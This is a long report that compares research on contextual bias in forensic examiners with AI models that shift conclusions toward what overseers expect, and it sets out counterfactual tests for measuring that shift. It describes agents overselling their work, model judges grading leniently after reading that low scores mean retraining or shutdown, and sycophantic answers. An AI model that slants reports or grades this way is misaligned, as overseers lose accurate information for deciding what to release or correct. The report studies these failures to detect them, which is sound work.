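# What research on bias in forensic examiners teaches about AI models that tell their overseers what they expect

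## The shared problem: an examiner who knows which answer is expected

Contextual bias is a change in an expert's judgment caused by case information irrelevant to the question asked. Researchers have documented it mainly in crime laboratories, where an examiner who hears that a suspect has confessed becomes more likely to match the suspect's fingerprint to the one from the scene. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, seem to behave in much the same way. When a request to analyse data or grade work shows which answer would be welcome, the model's conclusion often moves toward that answer.

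In this report, an overseer is the person, team or system that sets a model's task, judges its output or decides what happens to it. An overseer-pleasing output is a conclusion that moves toward what the overseer appears to expect or want, even though the evidence hasn't changed. One form of this is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or favour its user. A model can also lean toward the test result a company hopes for when no user is involved.

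Some crime laboratories now withhold certain facts from examiners, control the order in which they see the rest, and have a colleague repeat the work without knowing the first result. People who design AI evaluations need similar safeguards, but whether they can borrow these depends on the details of both jobs.

### What a forensic examiner decides

Much forensic work consists of comparing a trace from the crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint or a spent cartridge case, with reference material from a known source, such as the suspect's own fingerprint or a cartridge that the laboratory has fired from the suspect's gun. The examiner reports whether the two share a source. PCAST, the council of scientists that advised President Obama, called these feature-comparison methods in its 2016 report and sorted them by how much judgment they require. An objective method defines every step precisely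 enough for a machine to carry it out. A subjective method leaves key steps to the examiner, such as deciding whether two patterns are similar enough to count as a match. Analyzing DNA from a single person is objective, while fingerprint comparison is mostly subjective.

American fingerprint examiners follow a procedure called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification), which Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025) describe in *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*. The examiner first studies the print from the scene and decides whether it has enough detail to be worth comparing. The examiner then compares it with the suspect's print, looking for ridge details that agree and for differences that cannot be explained by how the print was made. The examiner reaches one of three conclusions: identification (same source), exclusion (different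 sources) or inconclusive. A second examiner then checks the conclusion.

ACE-V contains no rule for how much agreement is enough. Thompson (2023) notes in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* that examiners decide in their heads, without recorded measurements. Firearms examiners have a written standard, but it asks for "sufficient agreement" between two sets of marks, and Albright (2022) points out in *How to make better forensic decisions* that each examiner has to interpret that phrase from experience. Examiners differ in how much agreement they require. Aggadi and colleagues gave 56 working examiners pairs of prints that had divided earlier examiners, and those who reported more stress, or a stronger need for definite answers, made more identifications. The two prints in each pair came from the same finger, so the result concerns where examiners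 draw the line, not how often they get it wrong.

Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, calls this latitude "forensic degrees of freedom". The more of it an examiner has, the more room there is for bias. Even a small drop in the threshold for declaring a match can make an identification much weaker evidence. Thompson modelled fingerprint decisions as a cut-off on a scale of perceived similarity, using data from a large accuracy study. At the cut-off used by the examiners in that study, an identification was about 500 times more likely for prints from the same finger than for prints from different fingers. Lowering the cut-off by about a quarter of a standard deviation halves that ratio to about 250, and lowering it by about one standard deviation reduces it to 39. The ratio falls because the examiner catches only a few more true matches, while false matches increase much faster.

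A confession could lower the cut-off, and it is task-irrelevant information, meaning that it does not help the examiner answer the question by applying their own method to the evidence. It may be excellent evidence of guilt, but two prints from the same finger look equally alike whether or not their owner has confessed. If the confession leads the examiner to call a doubtful comparison an identification, the jury hears about a confession and a fingerprint match, takes them for separate pieces of evidence, and counts the confession twice.

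Dror argues that the bias affects competent and well-meaning examiners, usually without their noticing, and that neither experience nor willpower protects them. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* recounts an early experiment in which examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing of a confession or an alibi.

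### How language models came to do similar work

A language model first learns to predict text, which lets it continue almost any passage but does not make it answer questions reliably. Developers therefore train it further on people's judgments of its answers. In the basic version, the model writes two answers to the same request, a person picks the better one, and training makes similar answers more likely. Often a second model learns to predict people's choices and supplies most of the scores used in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers.

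People can only reward what looks good to them, and agreement often does. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) write that sycophancy appears to be a default result of training on human rewards.

In a chat, a flattering answer mostly harms the person who asked, but models now also write reports that other people act on. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) analyse questions such as whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred as its final report. An analysis took about fifteen minutes and cost $1.68.

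The agent can choose among a hundred defensible analyses, which gives it the same sort of latitude that the missing rule in ACE-V gives the fingerprint examiner. In one case, two agents whose instructions gave them opposite beliefs about immigration got nearly the same negative estimate. One took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries and kept looking. Final conclusions tended to follow the assigned beliefs, but those beliefs were part of the role the agent had to play, not the views of an overseer it might please. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) is closer to the overseer problem. It reports that, on data with a known right answer, models' estimates moved away from that answer and toward the result the user seemed to want.

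Models also grade other models, and a model that does this is called a model judge. Model judges now do much more than score a paragraph. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real scientific requests, three judges from three companies read a log of each run and opened about four of its output files before scoring. The 4,806 assessments cost just under $1,000, and this low cost largely explains why models are replacing human graders.

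Some models act as investigators too. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic's auditing agents found notable behaviours in real models, some of which went into the company's published assessment of Claude 4. Anthropic again ran an automated audit of Mythos 5.1's behaviour before release, and the model's system card has a section for Claude's own review of the assessment, a role that a crime laboratory would be unlikely to give a suspect.

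### Three parties who can lean

This invented example, which later sections extend, shows who might be biased. Suppose a company's chatbot gives in when users press it for unsafe doses of medication. A team trains in a fix, then asks an AI agent to read 400 conversations, half from before the fix and half from after, mark each as a failure or not, and report whether the fix worked. In the request, the team mentions that it has spent a month on the fix and hopes to release it on Friday. A model judge grades the agent's report. The team's leader reads the report and the grade, then decides whether to release the fix.

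Suppose the earlier conversations contain 30 clear failures and the later ones 24, and each half also has 20 borderline cases in which the chatbot gave a partial or hedged answer. An agent that counts every borderline case as a failure will report a drop from 25% to 22%. If it counts them only in the earlier half, it will report a drop from 25% to 12%, and the fix will appear to have halved the problem. If it counts them only in the later half, it will report a rise from 15% to 22%. A reader who checked any single borderline label would find it defensible.

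The agent itself is the obvious source of overstated results. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher who ran agents on long, hard-to-check projects describes them overselling their work and playing down its problems. That is one person's experience, mostly with models that Anthropic has since replaced. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for the same pattern in real coding sessions and found it rare per session, but coding agents now run so many sessions that the total is large. Newer models are better only in some respects. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have finished a task less often than its predecessors but is "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models.

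The model judge can also be biased. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that judges gave more lenient verdicts on identical text after reading that low scores would get the evaluated model retrained or shut down. Such bias also complicates research on the problem. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) uses a model judge to detect shifts in other models' conclusions, and treats the judge's labels with caution because the wording of a request may sway the judge too.

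Selected evidence can also mislead the human reader. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a person who reasons perfectly but receives examples that an AI system has picked to fit the person's own hypothesis. If the person takes these examples for a fair sample of the world, they become more confident even when the hypothesis is false. Real people, who already favour confirming evidence, should do worse. Careful review of the finished report may not correct the problem. Miao and colleagues had three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics rate each of 40 agent-written analyses. The majority found no major error in 31, although agents with opposing beliefs had written them. The reviewers saw one finished analysis at a time, after the selection had happened. Human review is still standard practice in some places. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from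 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions a manual review for all the capability evaluations that the institute publishes.

| Party in AI oversight | In the example | Forensic counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reports | Agent that reads the 400 conversations | Examiner | An examiner has a career and a reputation to protect. A model has neither, but its training has already rewarded approval. |
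| Model judge | Model that grades the report | Verifying examiner | A verifier examines the evidence again. A judge may see only the report, and may be a copy of the model that wrote it. |
| Human who reviews | Team leader | Court or investigator | A court hears from an opposing side. The team leader asked the question and wants a particular answer, which is closer to a detective's position. |

### The argument to be tested

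The case for borrowing from forensic science rests on an analogy. In both settings, the conclusion shifts toward what is expected even though the evidence stays the same, and it can shift most when the evidence is ambiguous. Some laboratory procedures reduce this bias in examiners, so adapted versions should also reduce models' tendency to tell overseers what they expect.

How far to trust the analogy between examiners and models depends on why each procedure works in the laboratory. Blinding, which means keeping a piece of information from whoever makes the judgment, works for any judge, human or not, because information the judge never receives cannot affect the conclusion. Christian and Mazor found a form of blinding that no laboratory could use, since nobody can wipe an examiner's memory and ask again. Telling a model to ignore a biasing detail did not make it answer as though it had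 never seen the detail, but letting it consult a fresh copy of itself, which received the same question without the detail, brought its answers much closer to that. Other procedures may depend more on how people in particular form and defend impressions, so applying them to models relies more on the analogy.

The comparison with human examiners could fail because the bias may have a different cause. Dror explains human bias as a by-product of how the brain uses expectations to process sensory information. A model's bias may instead be a habit that training has rewarded. If so, taking the team's hopes out of the request removes a cue but leaves the habit in place, and the agent with the 400 conversations may still assume that people who build a fix would like to hear that it works.

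Information also reaches examiners and models by different routes. In a laboratory it comes mainly through paperwork and conversations with the police; Dror cites a finding that over 40% of requests for fingerprint examination include the suspect's criminal history. A model takes in everything in its input, including dates and folder names. To hide from the judges which company's model had produced each run, *K-Bench* had to replace directory names, black out company names in the text and withhold the price per token (the unit of text by which companies bill), which would have identified the company, but the writing style remained. Even a label that doesn't express what anyone wants can matter. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) presented the same election data as coming from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country, in one of several tests where the description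 alone could change agents' conclusions.

Finally, there may be no independent second examiner. Forensic laboratories have this problem too. In April 2024 an Oregon court refused to admit a firearms examiner's verification because, as Dror recounts, the verifier had known the first examiner's conclusion. A laboratory can fix this by finding a colleague who does not know the conclusion. But two copies of one model share every habit from training, regardless of what either has read about the case. *K-Bench* drew its judges from three companies for roughly this reason, but different companies' models learn from much of the same text and from the same kind of human approval. If the judge in the example is a copy of the agent, both may be too lenient about the same borderline conversations, and a good grade then adds very little to the report.

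## What experiments on forensic examiners found

Copying the safeguards of crime laboratories makes sense only if expectations change examiners' conclusions by enough to matter. The first experiment on working examiners grew out of a disagreement between Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, and David Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory. Dror wondered whether fingerprint examiners would stand by their past matches if they saw the same prints again in a different context. Charlton was certain that they would. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* recounts that he urged Dror not to waste his time, but they went ahead with the test.

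### Old matches in a new context

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. Each had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year without knowing when. For each expert, the researchers took a different pair of prints from the archives, one from a crime scene and one from a suspect, that the expert had declared a match in 2000. Two outside experts who knew nothing of the study confirmed that all five pairs matched.

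A colleague then asked each participant to examine the pair, and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Participants had their usual equipment and unlimited time, and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. Only one again declared a match. Three declared a definite non-match, and one now thought the prints held too little information to decide.

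Differences between experts cannot explain this result, because the researchers compared each expert's judgment with their own earlier one. But the experiment had no control group that re-examined old prints without being told a story about them. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time. At that rate, four or more experts out of five would change their minds in about one such experiment in 2,000. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore a poor explanation unless these prints were unusually hard.

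Dror and colleagues defend their small sample by arguing that if they had tested ten times as many experts, and none of the additional experts had changed their minds, about 10% would still have proved susceptible. The exact figure is four in 50, or 8%. Examiners are inconsistent at least that often without any misleading story, so the argument proves less than it seems to.

The story was also much stronger than ordinary case information, since it more or less told the experts the answer. All four changes were away from a match, so although the paper's title warns of erroneous identifications, the experiment didn't produce any.

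### Confessions and alibis

Dror and Charlton then tested the effect of more routine information on six other experts, each with at least five years' experience. Each expert received eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, four that they had declared matches and four that they had excluded. Two pairs in each group of four were difficult. The head of the laboratory told the experts that the work was for an assessment project on problematic prints. Charlton's doctoral thesis, *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science* (2011), contains each expert's results.

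Four of the eight pairs came with case information that contradicted the expert's earlier decision. An expert who had called a pair a match might read that the suspect had been in police custody at the time of the crime, and one who had called it an exclusion might read that the suspect had confessed. The other four pairs came with no case information and served as controls.

The experts changed 4 of 24 decisions (the 17% mentioned earlier) when they had case information and 2 of 24 (8%) when they had none. Charlton attributes the whole 17% to the biasing context, but the 8% rate without case information suggests that about half of it was ordinary inconsistency. The difference between the two rates could easily be luck. If the information had no effect, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least four of the six changes fell among the decisions made with it.

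The thesis also makes it possible to separate the two kinds of information:

| Expert's earlier decision | Information on the sheet | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Match | None | 1 of 12 |
| Match | Pointed to exclusion, such as an alibi | 4 of 12 |
| Exclusion | None | 1 of 12 |
| Exclusion | Pointed to a match, such as a confession | 0 of 12 |

In this experiment, a confession never turned an exclusion into a match, although confessions are the usual example of how case information could produce a false match. The only exclusion that became a match was a control pair. Charlton suggests that examiners need less evidence to exclude a suspect than to identify one. If so, an alibi would change a decision more easily than a confession would, but the experiment was too small to confirm this. One expert also accounted for half of all the changes, while two of the six repeated all their earlier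 decisions.

### A DNA mixture from a real case

DNA evidence has a better reputation than fingerprint evidence, and deserves it when the sample is clean and comes from one person. A mixture, which contains DNA from several people, is harder to interpret. An instrument displays the sample as a chart of peaks, and the examiner has to judge whether a suspect's profile could be part of the mixture.

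*Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) uses the records of a gang rape case in Georgia. One attacker had agreed to testify against other men in return for a lesser sentence. State law required corroboration before a court could hear his testimony, so the prosecution needed the DNA evidence to support it. Working in that context, the original analysts concluded that one of the accused, who denied taking part, could not be excluded as a contributor to the mixture.

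The researchers gave the same charts to 17 examiners who had no involvement in the case. All worked in one accredited government laboratory and had about nine years' experience on average. They received the DNA profiles of the victim and three suspects and technical details such as the DNA concentration, but no account of the crime or the plea bargain. Only one examiner agreed with the original conclusion, while four found the evidence inconclusive and twelve excluded the suspect.

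The most secure finding is that the 17 examiners disagreed although they had the same data and followed the same guidelines. Whether the plea bargain biased the original analysts is less certain, because nobody randomly assigned examiners to hear about it and the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways. Dror and Hampikian acknowledge that scientific conclusions are hard to draw from real casework. Nobody knows whether the suspect's DNA was in the mixture, so the twelve who excluded him could be wrong.

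Laboratories can disagree widely even without bias. Dror and Hampikian describe an exercise in which John Butler of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent many laboratories identical data from a DNA mixture. The laboratories' statistics for including the same person ranged from 1 in 434,600 to about 1 in 1.2 quadrillion.

### A wider search, and weaker effects

Cooper and Meterko (2019), in *Cognitive bias research in forensic science*, looked for every study of cognitive bias in the field and found 29, covering 14 disciplines. In 22 of them, the participants were working examiners or trainees, sometimes alongside students. Nine studies found bias from information about the suspect or the crime, four from the way examiners handle comparison samples, and four from knowing an earlier conclusion. Researchers from Cooper and Meterko's organisation give some examples in a guest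 post for CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics. One study tested whether the clothes found with a skeleton affected anthropologists' judgment of its sex from the bones. Others tested whether comparing a hair from the scene with one suspect's hair, rather than with a line-up of several people's, affected examiners' conclusions.

The review makes it unlikely that the whole effect is an accident of two small fingerprint experiments. But 11 of the 29 studies concerned fingerprints and no other discipline had more than three, so there is little evidence about any other single discipline. Two of the studies were too flawed to be useful as evidence. The count also doesn't measure the size of the effect, and journals may be more willing to publish experiments that find bias than ones that don't. The reviewers work for the Innocence Project, which seeks to free wrongly convicted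 people and so has a stake in the question, though that is no reason to doubt their count.

A more recent experiment found that what participants read about a case had no effect on their decisions. In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (2024), Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues asked fingerprint examiners and students to compare fingerprints and footwear impressions from a mock crime. Some participants read a full summary of the case, some read a version without the irrelevant details, and some read no summary.

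That result counts against any claim that case information always biases examiners. It is weaker evidence about whether withholding information works, because if the full summary biased nobody, there was no bias for removing it to reduce. Pena and colleagues also found that the examiners outperformed the students on fingerprints but not on footwear. A student who struggles with a fingerprint may rely on the case summary in a way that a trained examiner would not, so experiments on students can mislead in either direction.

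Other experiments have found small effects. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people recruited online five-second videos in the style of security footage. After each video, participants read that a "super-recognizer", someone with an exceptional memory for faces, had judged that the next photograph matched the person in the video, that one had judged that it didn't, or that none had seen it. Participants then decided for themselves whether the photograph matched. The researchers scored them out of six in each condition.

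When the photograph showed the person from the video, participants got an average of 4.94 out of six right without an opinion and 4.53 after a false "no match", a drop of about seven percentage points. When the photograph showed someone else, a false "match" lowered the score from 4.72 to 4.53, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. As in the experiment with confessions and alibis, information that pointed away from a match had the clearer effect.

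Some of this shift may be reasonable. A person with an ordinary memory for faces has good reason to give weight to an expert's opinion, and participants couldn't know that the supposed expert was right only half the time. These reasons don't justify the same shift in a later examiner who is supposed to give an independent opinion.

### Where an expectation can come from

The experiments mostly vary what the examiner hears about the case. Dror lists eight sources of bias in three groups: the case, the person doing the work and human nature.

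| Group | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The case | The evidence itself | Injuries to a child provoke anger and a wish to see the case solved |
| The case | Reference material | An examiner who has studied the suspect's print looks for its features in the smudged one |
| The case | Contextual information | The examiner hears that the suspect has a criminal record |
| The person | Base rates | A pathologist has seen many similar deaths turn out to be homicides |
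| The person | Organisational factors | An expert leans toward the side that is paying |
| The person | Training and education | Police officers learn to presume that a suspect is guilty |
| The person | Personal factors | A detective was once a victim of the same kind of crime |
| Human nature | The workings of the brain | Expectations guide attention before any deliberate judgment |

Four of these can lead an examiner to expect a particular answer. Contextual information is the most obvious. Reference material is less obvious because an examiner has to see both fingerprints to compare them. But an examiner who sees the suspect's print first can interpret the unclear print from the scene to fit it. Dror applies the same reasoning to jurors. He thinks they should hear a recording before they read the transcript, because reading the transcript first leads them to expect certain words.

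Base rates and organisational factors can bias an examiner without anyone telling the examiner anything about the case. In one of Dror's examples, a pathologist has learned from past cases that a child who dies in the care of the mother's boyfriend is more often a homicide victim than one who dies in the care of a relative. The pathologist may then reach different conclusions from identical medical findings, depending on who was looking after the child. In another example, a pathologist may prefer to call a death in police custody "natural" or "undetermined" because either word can avoid a full investigation.

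A laboratory can withhold a confession from an examiner or delay showing them the suspect's print. Examiners already know their own past cases and employer, but the laboratory can sometimes hide the detail that would make this knowledge influence them, such as who was caring for the child. The list doesn't show how strong any of the eight sources of bias is, and the experiments with examiners haven't tested most of them.

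### Why knowing about bias is not enough

*Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, a 2017 survey of 403 experienced examiners from 21 countries, found that most thought bias was a problem in forensic science but few believed it affected them. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice bias much more readily in others than in oneself. The examiners regarded their own judgments as nearly infallible. Many opposed precautions that are routine in other sciences and thought willpower alone could prevent bias.

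Dror holds that expectations shape what examiners see without their noticing. If he is right, willpower is a poor defence against bias, because an examiner who tries harder to be fair is still weighing an impression that is already skewed. Dror adds that the effort can even backfire, since trying not to think about something can keep it in mind.

The Madrid experiment fits this account, because all five experts had instructions to ignore the story and four changed their decisions anyway. Curley and colleagues describe a similar result in earlier research on face matching, where a computer's invented verdicts influenced people who had been asked to disregard them. Such instructions may still help. The Madrid experiment had no group without them, so the story might have swayed all five experts if nobody had warned them.

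One of the five examiners in the Madrid experiment kept to the original match, and Dror and colleagues take this as proof that greater objectivity is possible. Some examiners may be as resistant to bias as they believe. But if bias operates below awareness, examiners who resisted it will feel no more sure than those who didn't, so a laboratory can't tell them apart by asking.

Experience doesn't reliably help either. ISHI News' *The Effects of Bias on Crime Scene Investigators* describes an experiment by van den Eeden and colleagues in which experienced investigators and students collected evidence at a scene. Those led to expect a murder secured the most traces, and those led to expect a suicide secured the fewest. Experience made no significant difference to how many traces they secured. By the end, most participants believed the scene was a murder, so the evidence could still change their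 minds. But any later examination would have lacked the traces the suicide group hadn't collected.

In the face recognition experiment, scores on a standard test of memory for faces did not predict how well participants did. This is sometimes taken to show that skill gives no protection against bias. But only one of the 195 participants scored high enough to count as a super-recognizer, so the experiment can't be used to determine whether a police force's specialists are immune.

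### Do the experiments overstate the danger?

Examiners have objected that five people are too few to prove anything and that a notorious FBI error is nothing like an ordinary case file. A speaker whose slides are on the website of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, answered both objections by citing the second experiment of 2006. That answer is weak because the experiment tested only six experts, and with ordinary case information the effect shrank to a size that chance could explain.

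Outside researchers share some of these doubts. Curley, Munro and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Cognitive Bias in Forensic Decisions*, accept that irrelevant information can bias examiners, but they argue that flaws in method and artificial conditions limit how far the findings apply to real casework. They also consider the view that such information does not always lead to error. That is plainly true, because most information that reaches an examiner is presumably true, and a true hint pushes the examiner toward the right answer. In the face recognition experiment, a true "no match" improved accuracy. This can still be a problem for a court, which may count the same fact twice, once on its own and once through the examiner's conclusion.

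Dror and Hampikian offer a better reply to the charge of artificiality. They argue that an invented context influences examiners less than one they believe is real, so laboratory experiments may understate the problem. In a mock crime, nobody is waiting for the result and no victim is hoping for a conviction, which could explain why Pena and colleagues found no effect. But this argument has to be used sparingly, because if every experiment that finds no bias is dismissed as too artificial, no experiment can count against the theory.

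Nobody can say how often bias leads to a wrong result in real cases because, as Charlton points out, the criminal justice system rarely provides the right answers. The examiners who think such errors are rare therefore have no better figures than their critics. Even in the 2006 experiments, the "correct" answer was the expert's own earlier decision, supported by two other experts, so a changed decision shows inconsistency but not necessarily error.

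The remaining evidence shows a strong effect from one extreme story and an uncertain effect from routine information. Studies in other disciplines mostly found effects in the same direction. This justifies precautions that are easy to adopt, especially where a wrong match could send someone to prison, but it doesn't support the claim that examiners routinely find whatever the police want.

### Ambiguity and discretion

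The evidence is stronger on where bias appears. Before testing experts, Dror, Charlton and colleagues gave 27 university students 96 pairs of fingerprints, half clear and half ambiguous. Charlton reports that the students first judged some pairs with no background information, then others after reading about minor crimes such as bicycle theft, and then others after reading about violent crimes and seeing photographs of victims. In the last round, the words "guilty" and "same" also flashed briefly on the screen before each pair.

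The share of ambiguous pairs that students called a match rose from 47% to 49%, then 58%, and finally 66%. For the clear pairs, it stayed near 50%, the correct share, and ended slightly lower than it began. Tiredness or practice could have contributed to the rise, because the rounds always came in the same order. But a general drift toward calling everything a match should also have affected the clear pairs, which were mixed in with the ambiguous ones. The students also had to choose between "same" and "different", whereas an examiner can decline to decide.

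Experts show a similar pattern of being swayed more when the evidence is hard to judge, though the numbers are smaller. In the experiment with confessions and alibis, five of the six changed decisions concerned difficult pairs. The DNA examiners disagreed over a mixture, and Dror and Hampikian explicitly limit their conclusion to mixtures. The face recognition results fit the pattern less well. Wrong opinions did somewhat more damage when the video was blurred than when it was sharp, but the difference was too small for Curley and colleagues to rule out chance.

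Discretion matters for the same reason. An ambiguous print does little harm if a fixed rule requires the examiner to report it as inconclusive, but bias can sway the decision if the examiner may call it either way. In *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*, Bastian reports both that experts examining digital evidence agreed poorly with one another and that contextual information influenced what they observed.

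An average over a whole caseload can therefore hide this bias. If nine in ten comparisons are easy, an examiner may show almost no bias overall and still be unreliable on the hard ones. In the medical chatbot example, the agent would probably label the clear failures correctly whatever the team hoped to hear, so any bias would show mainly in the 40 borderline conversations.

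## Measuring whether a model's conclusion follows the overseer's expectation

The Madrid experiment used prints that the experts had judged years before. But nobody could know how each expert would have judged them that day without the story, because a person can see evidence for the first time only once. Researchers can tell different groups of examiners different things, but that measures only an average effect and can't show whether a hint changed the conclusion in a particular case.

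Unless the developer has added a memory, every new session with a language model starts from the same state, which makes Christian and Mazor's self-blinding possible. The identical starting state also lets a team give the same model the same evidence repeatedly and change a single sentence of the request. Two runs that differ only in the information suspected of causing bias form a counterfactual pair.

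### Running the test

Suppose the team in the medication example has released its fix and wants to know how often the chatbot still gives in. It collects 400 new conversations, of which 28 are clear failures and 40 are borderline, and asks an agent to flag the failures. To find out whether the agent's count depends on what the team expects, it could proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the evidence, along with the definition of a failure, the version of the model, its settings and its tools.
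2. Write three briefs that are identical except for one sentence. In the first, the team expects the fix to have worked. In the second, it expects the fix to have failed. The third leaves the sentence out.
3. Run each brief in a new session, so that no run can read another's labels.
4. Repeat each brief several times, because a model can answer the same request differently.
5. Compare the labels conversation by conversation, then the totals, then the written verdicts.

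The neutral brief is needed because agreement alone doesn't show that the overseer's expectation influenced the agent. An agent that reports success to a hopeful team may simply be right. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) therefore defines sycophancy as a change in the answer caused by the user's stated belief, and compares each answer with the answer to a matched question in which the opinion has been neutralised. A neutral brief also shows which of the two expectations changed the agent's conclusion.

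Writing a neutral prompt takes care. In the experiment on immigration and welfare by Miao and colleagues, the prompts that assign a belief also include an instruction to work rigorously, but the neutral prompt doesn't. A difference in results between a neutral run and the others could therefore come from either the assigned belief or the instruction.

The order of the claims can also distort the result. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, asked four older models to settle bets between the user and a friend on 100 factual questions. They ran each version of each question 50 times, in a new session each time, and swapped who was right and whose claim came first. When the user was wrong, a Gemini 2.5 model sided with the user 12.5% of the time if the user's claim came first and 23.9% if it came last. A test that always put the user's claim last would have counted this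 preference for the later answer as sycophancy.

### Two ways to add up the changes

Suppose the agent flags all 28 clear failures under every brief, and the repeated runs average out like this:

| What the brief says | Conversations flagged | Borderline conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The team expects success | 32 of 400 (8%) | 4 of 40 |
| Nothing about expectations | 48 of 400 (12%) | 20 of 40 |
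| The team expects failure | 60 of 400 (15%) | 32 of 40 |

Write pᵢ(b) for the share of runs under brief b in which the agent flags conversation i, and n for the number of conversations. The average shift is then

average shift = (1/n) × Σ [pᵢ(b) − pᵢ(neutral)]

The shift is (32 − 48)/400, or −4 percentage points, for the hopeful brief and (60 − 48)/400, or +3 points, for the pessimistic brief. Both shifts look small because most of the conversations are easy. Among the 40 borderline conversations alone, they are −40 and +30 points.

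The average shift can also be zero when the agent is biased, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the team's original task, there were 30 clear failures in the 200 conversations before the fix and 24 in the 200 after it, plus 20 borderline cases in each half. Suppose the agent always flags the clear failures, and under a neutral brief it also flags ten borderline cases in each half. It reports a failure rate of 20% before the fix and 17% after. Under a hopeful brief, it flags all 20 borderline cases in the earlier half and none in the later half, and reports a fall from 25% to 12%. The total is 74 flags both times, so the average shift is zero, but the apparent benefit of the fix has grown from 3 percentage points to 13.

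A second measure catches this by ignoring the direction of each change:

case-by-case distance = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ(b) − pᵢ(neutral)|

Here the agent changed 20 labels out of 400, so the distance is 5 points. But ordinary inconsistency also adds to the distance, since random changes can't cancel out either. The team should therefore run the neutral brief in two batches and measure the distance between them. If the neutral batches differ by 3 points, only the other 2 points need an explanation.

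Neither measure requires knowing the right labels, which helps when the evidence is ambiguous, but this also means that neither measures accuracy. An agent that overlooks the same ten failures under every brief scores zero on both. In Ben Natan and Tsur's bets, GPT-4o picked the wrong winner about 18% of the time, but its errors favoured the user over the friend by only about 3 points, so most of its mistakes had little to do with whose claim it was judging.

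*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) uses a ratio instead of a difference. It divides how often a model gives an answer when nudged toward it by how often the model gives that answer when nudged away, then takes the base-10 logarithm. In the example, the score would be log(60/32), or about 0.27. On 500 moral disputes from an internet forum, scores averaged 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, roughly a threefold difference, and 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly negative average on contentious debate questions, so it tended to move away from the user's view. An overseer therefore can't reliably correct for flattery by assuming that a model always shifts toward the user's view.

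Ratios become unreliable when one of the two rates is close to zero. The study's formula adds one millionth to each rate to avoid dividing by zero, so a model that gave the answer 93% of the time under one nudge and never under the other would score 5.97. That is the highest score in the study, and it nominally means that a nudge made an answer almost a million times more likely. Adding one thousandth instead would have cut the score to about 3. A difference in percentage points is easier to interpret.

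### When moving toward an opinion is reasonable

A counterfactual pair can show that an opinion changed the model's answer, but not that the model should have ignored the opinion. If a doctor tells a model that a patient probably has pneumonia, the model should raise its own estimate somewhat, because the doctor has seen the patient.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate this kind of learning from sycophancy. Models estimated probabilities, such as the chance that an unfinished negotiation would end in a certain way, from requests that contained no opinion, a named third person's opinion, or the same opinion in the user's own voice. The models knew nothing about either person's expertise, so the two opinions should have carried about the same weight. Any extra movement toward the user's opinion is the sycophantic part.

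They measure movement in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a move from 98% to 99% is a bigger change of mind than one from 50% to 51%. Suppose a model estimates a 60% probability when given no opinion, 70% when told that "Sarah" expects the outcome, and 80% when told that the user does. The log odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. The total shift is 0.98, of which 0.44 would have occurred whoever held the opinion and 0.54 is specific to the user.

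GPT-4o mini moved by 0.40 in total, but only 0.08 of that was specific to the user. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, moved by 0.55, all of it specific to the user, since a third person's opinion had no such effect. Without the split, comparing "user's opinion" with "no opinion" would have made the two models look much more alike than they were.

The split is still approximate. Mentioning only Sarah's view may hint that the user shares it, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, so some sycophancy may be counted in the "reasonable" part. The opposite error is also possible, because a real user often knows more about the matter than a stranger called Sarah and may deserve some of the extra weight.

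Atwell and colleagues also tested whether opinions made models less consistent with their own stated beliefs. A model first says how likely an outcome X is, and how likely some new evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate it should reach after seeing E:

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)]

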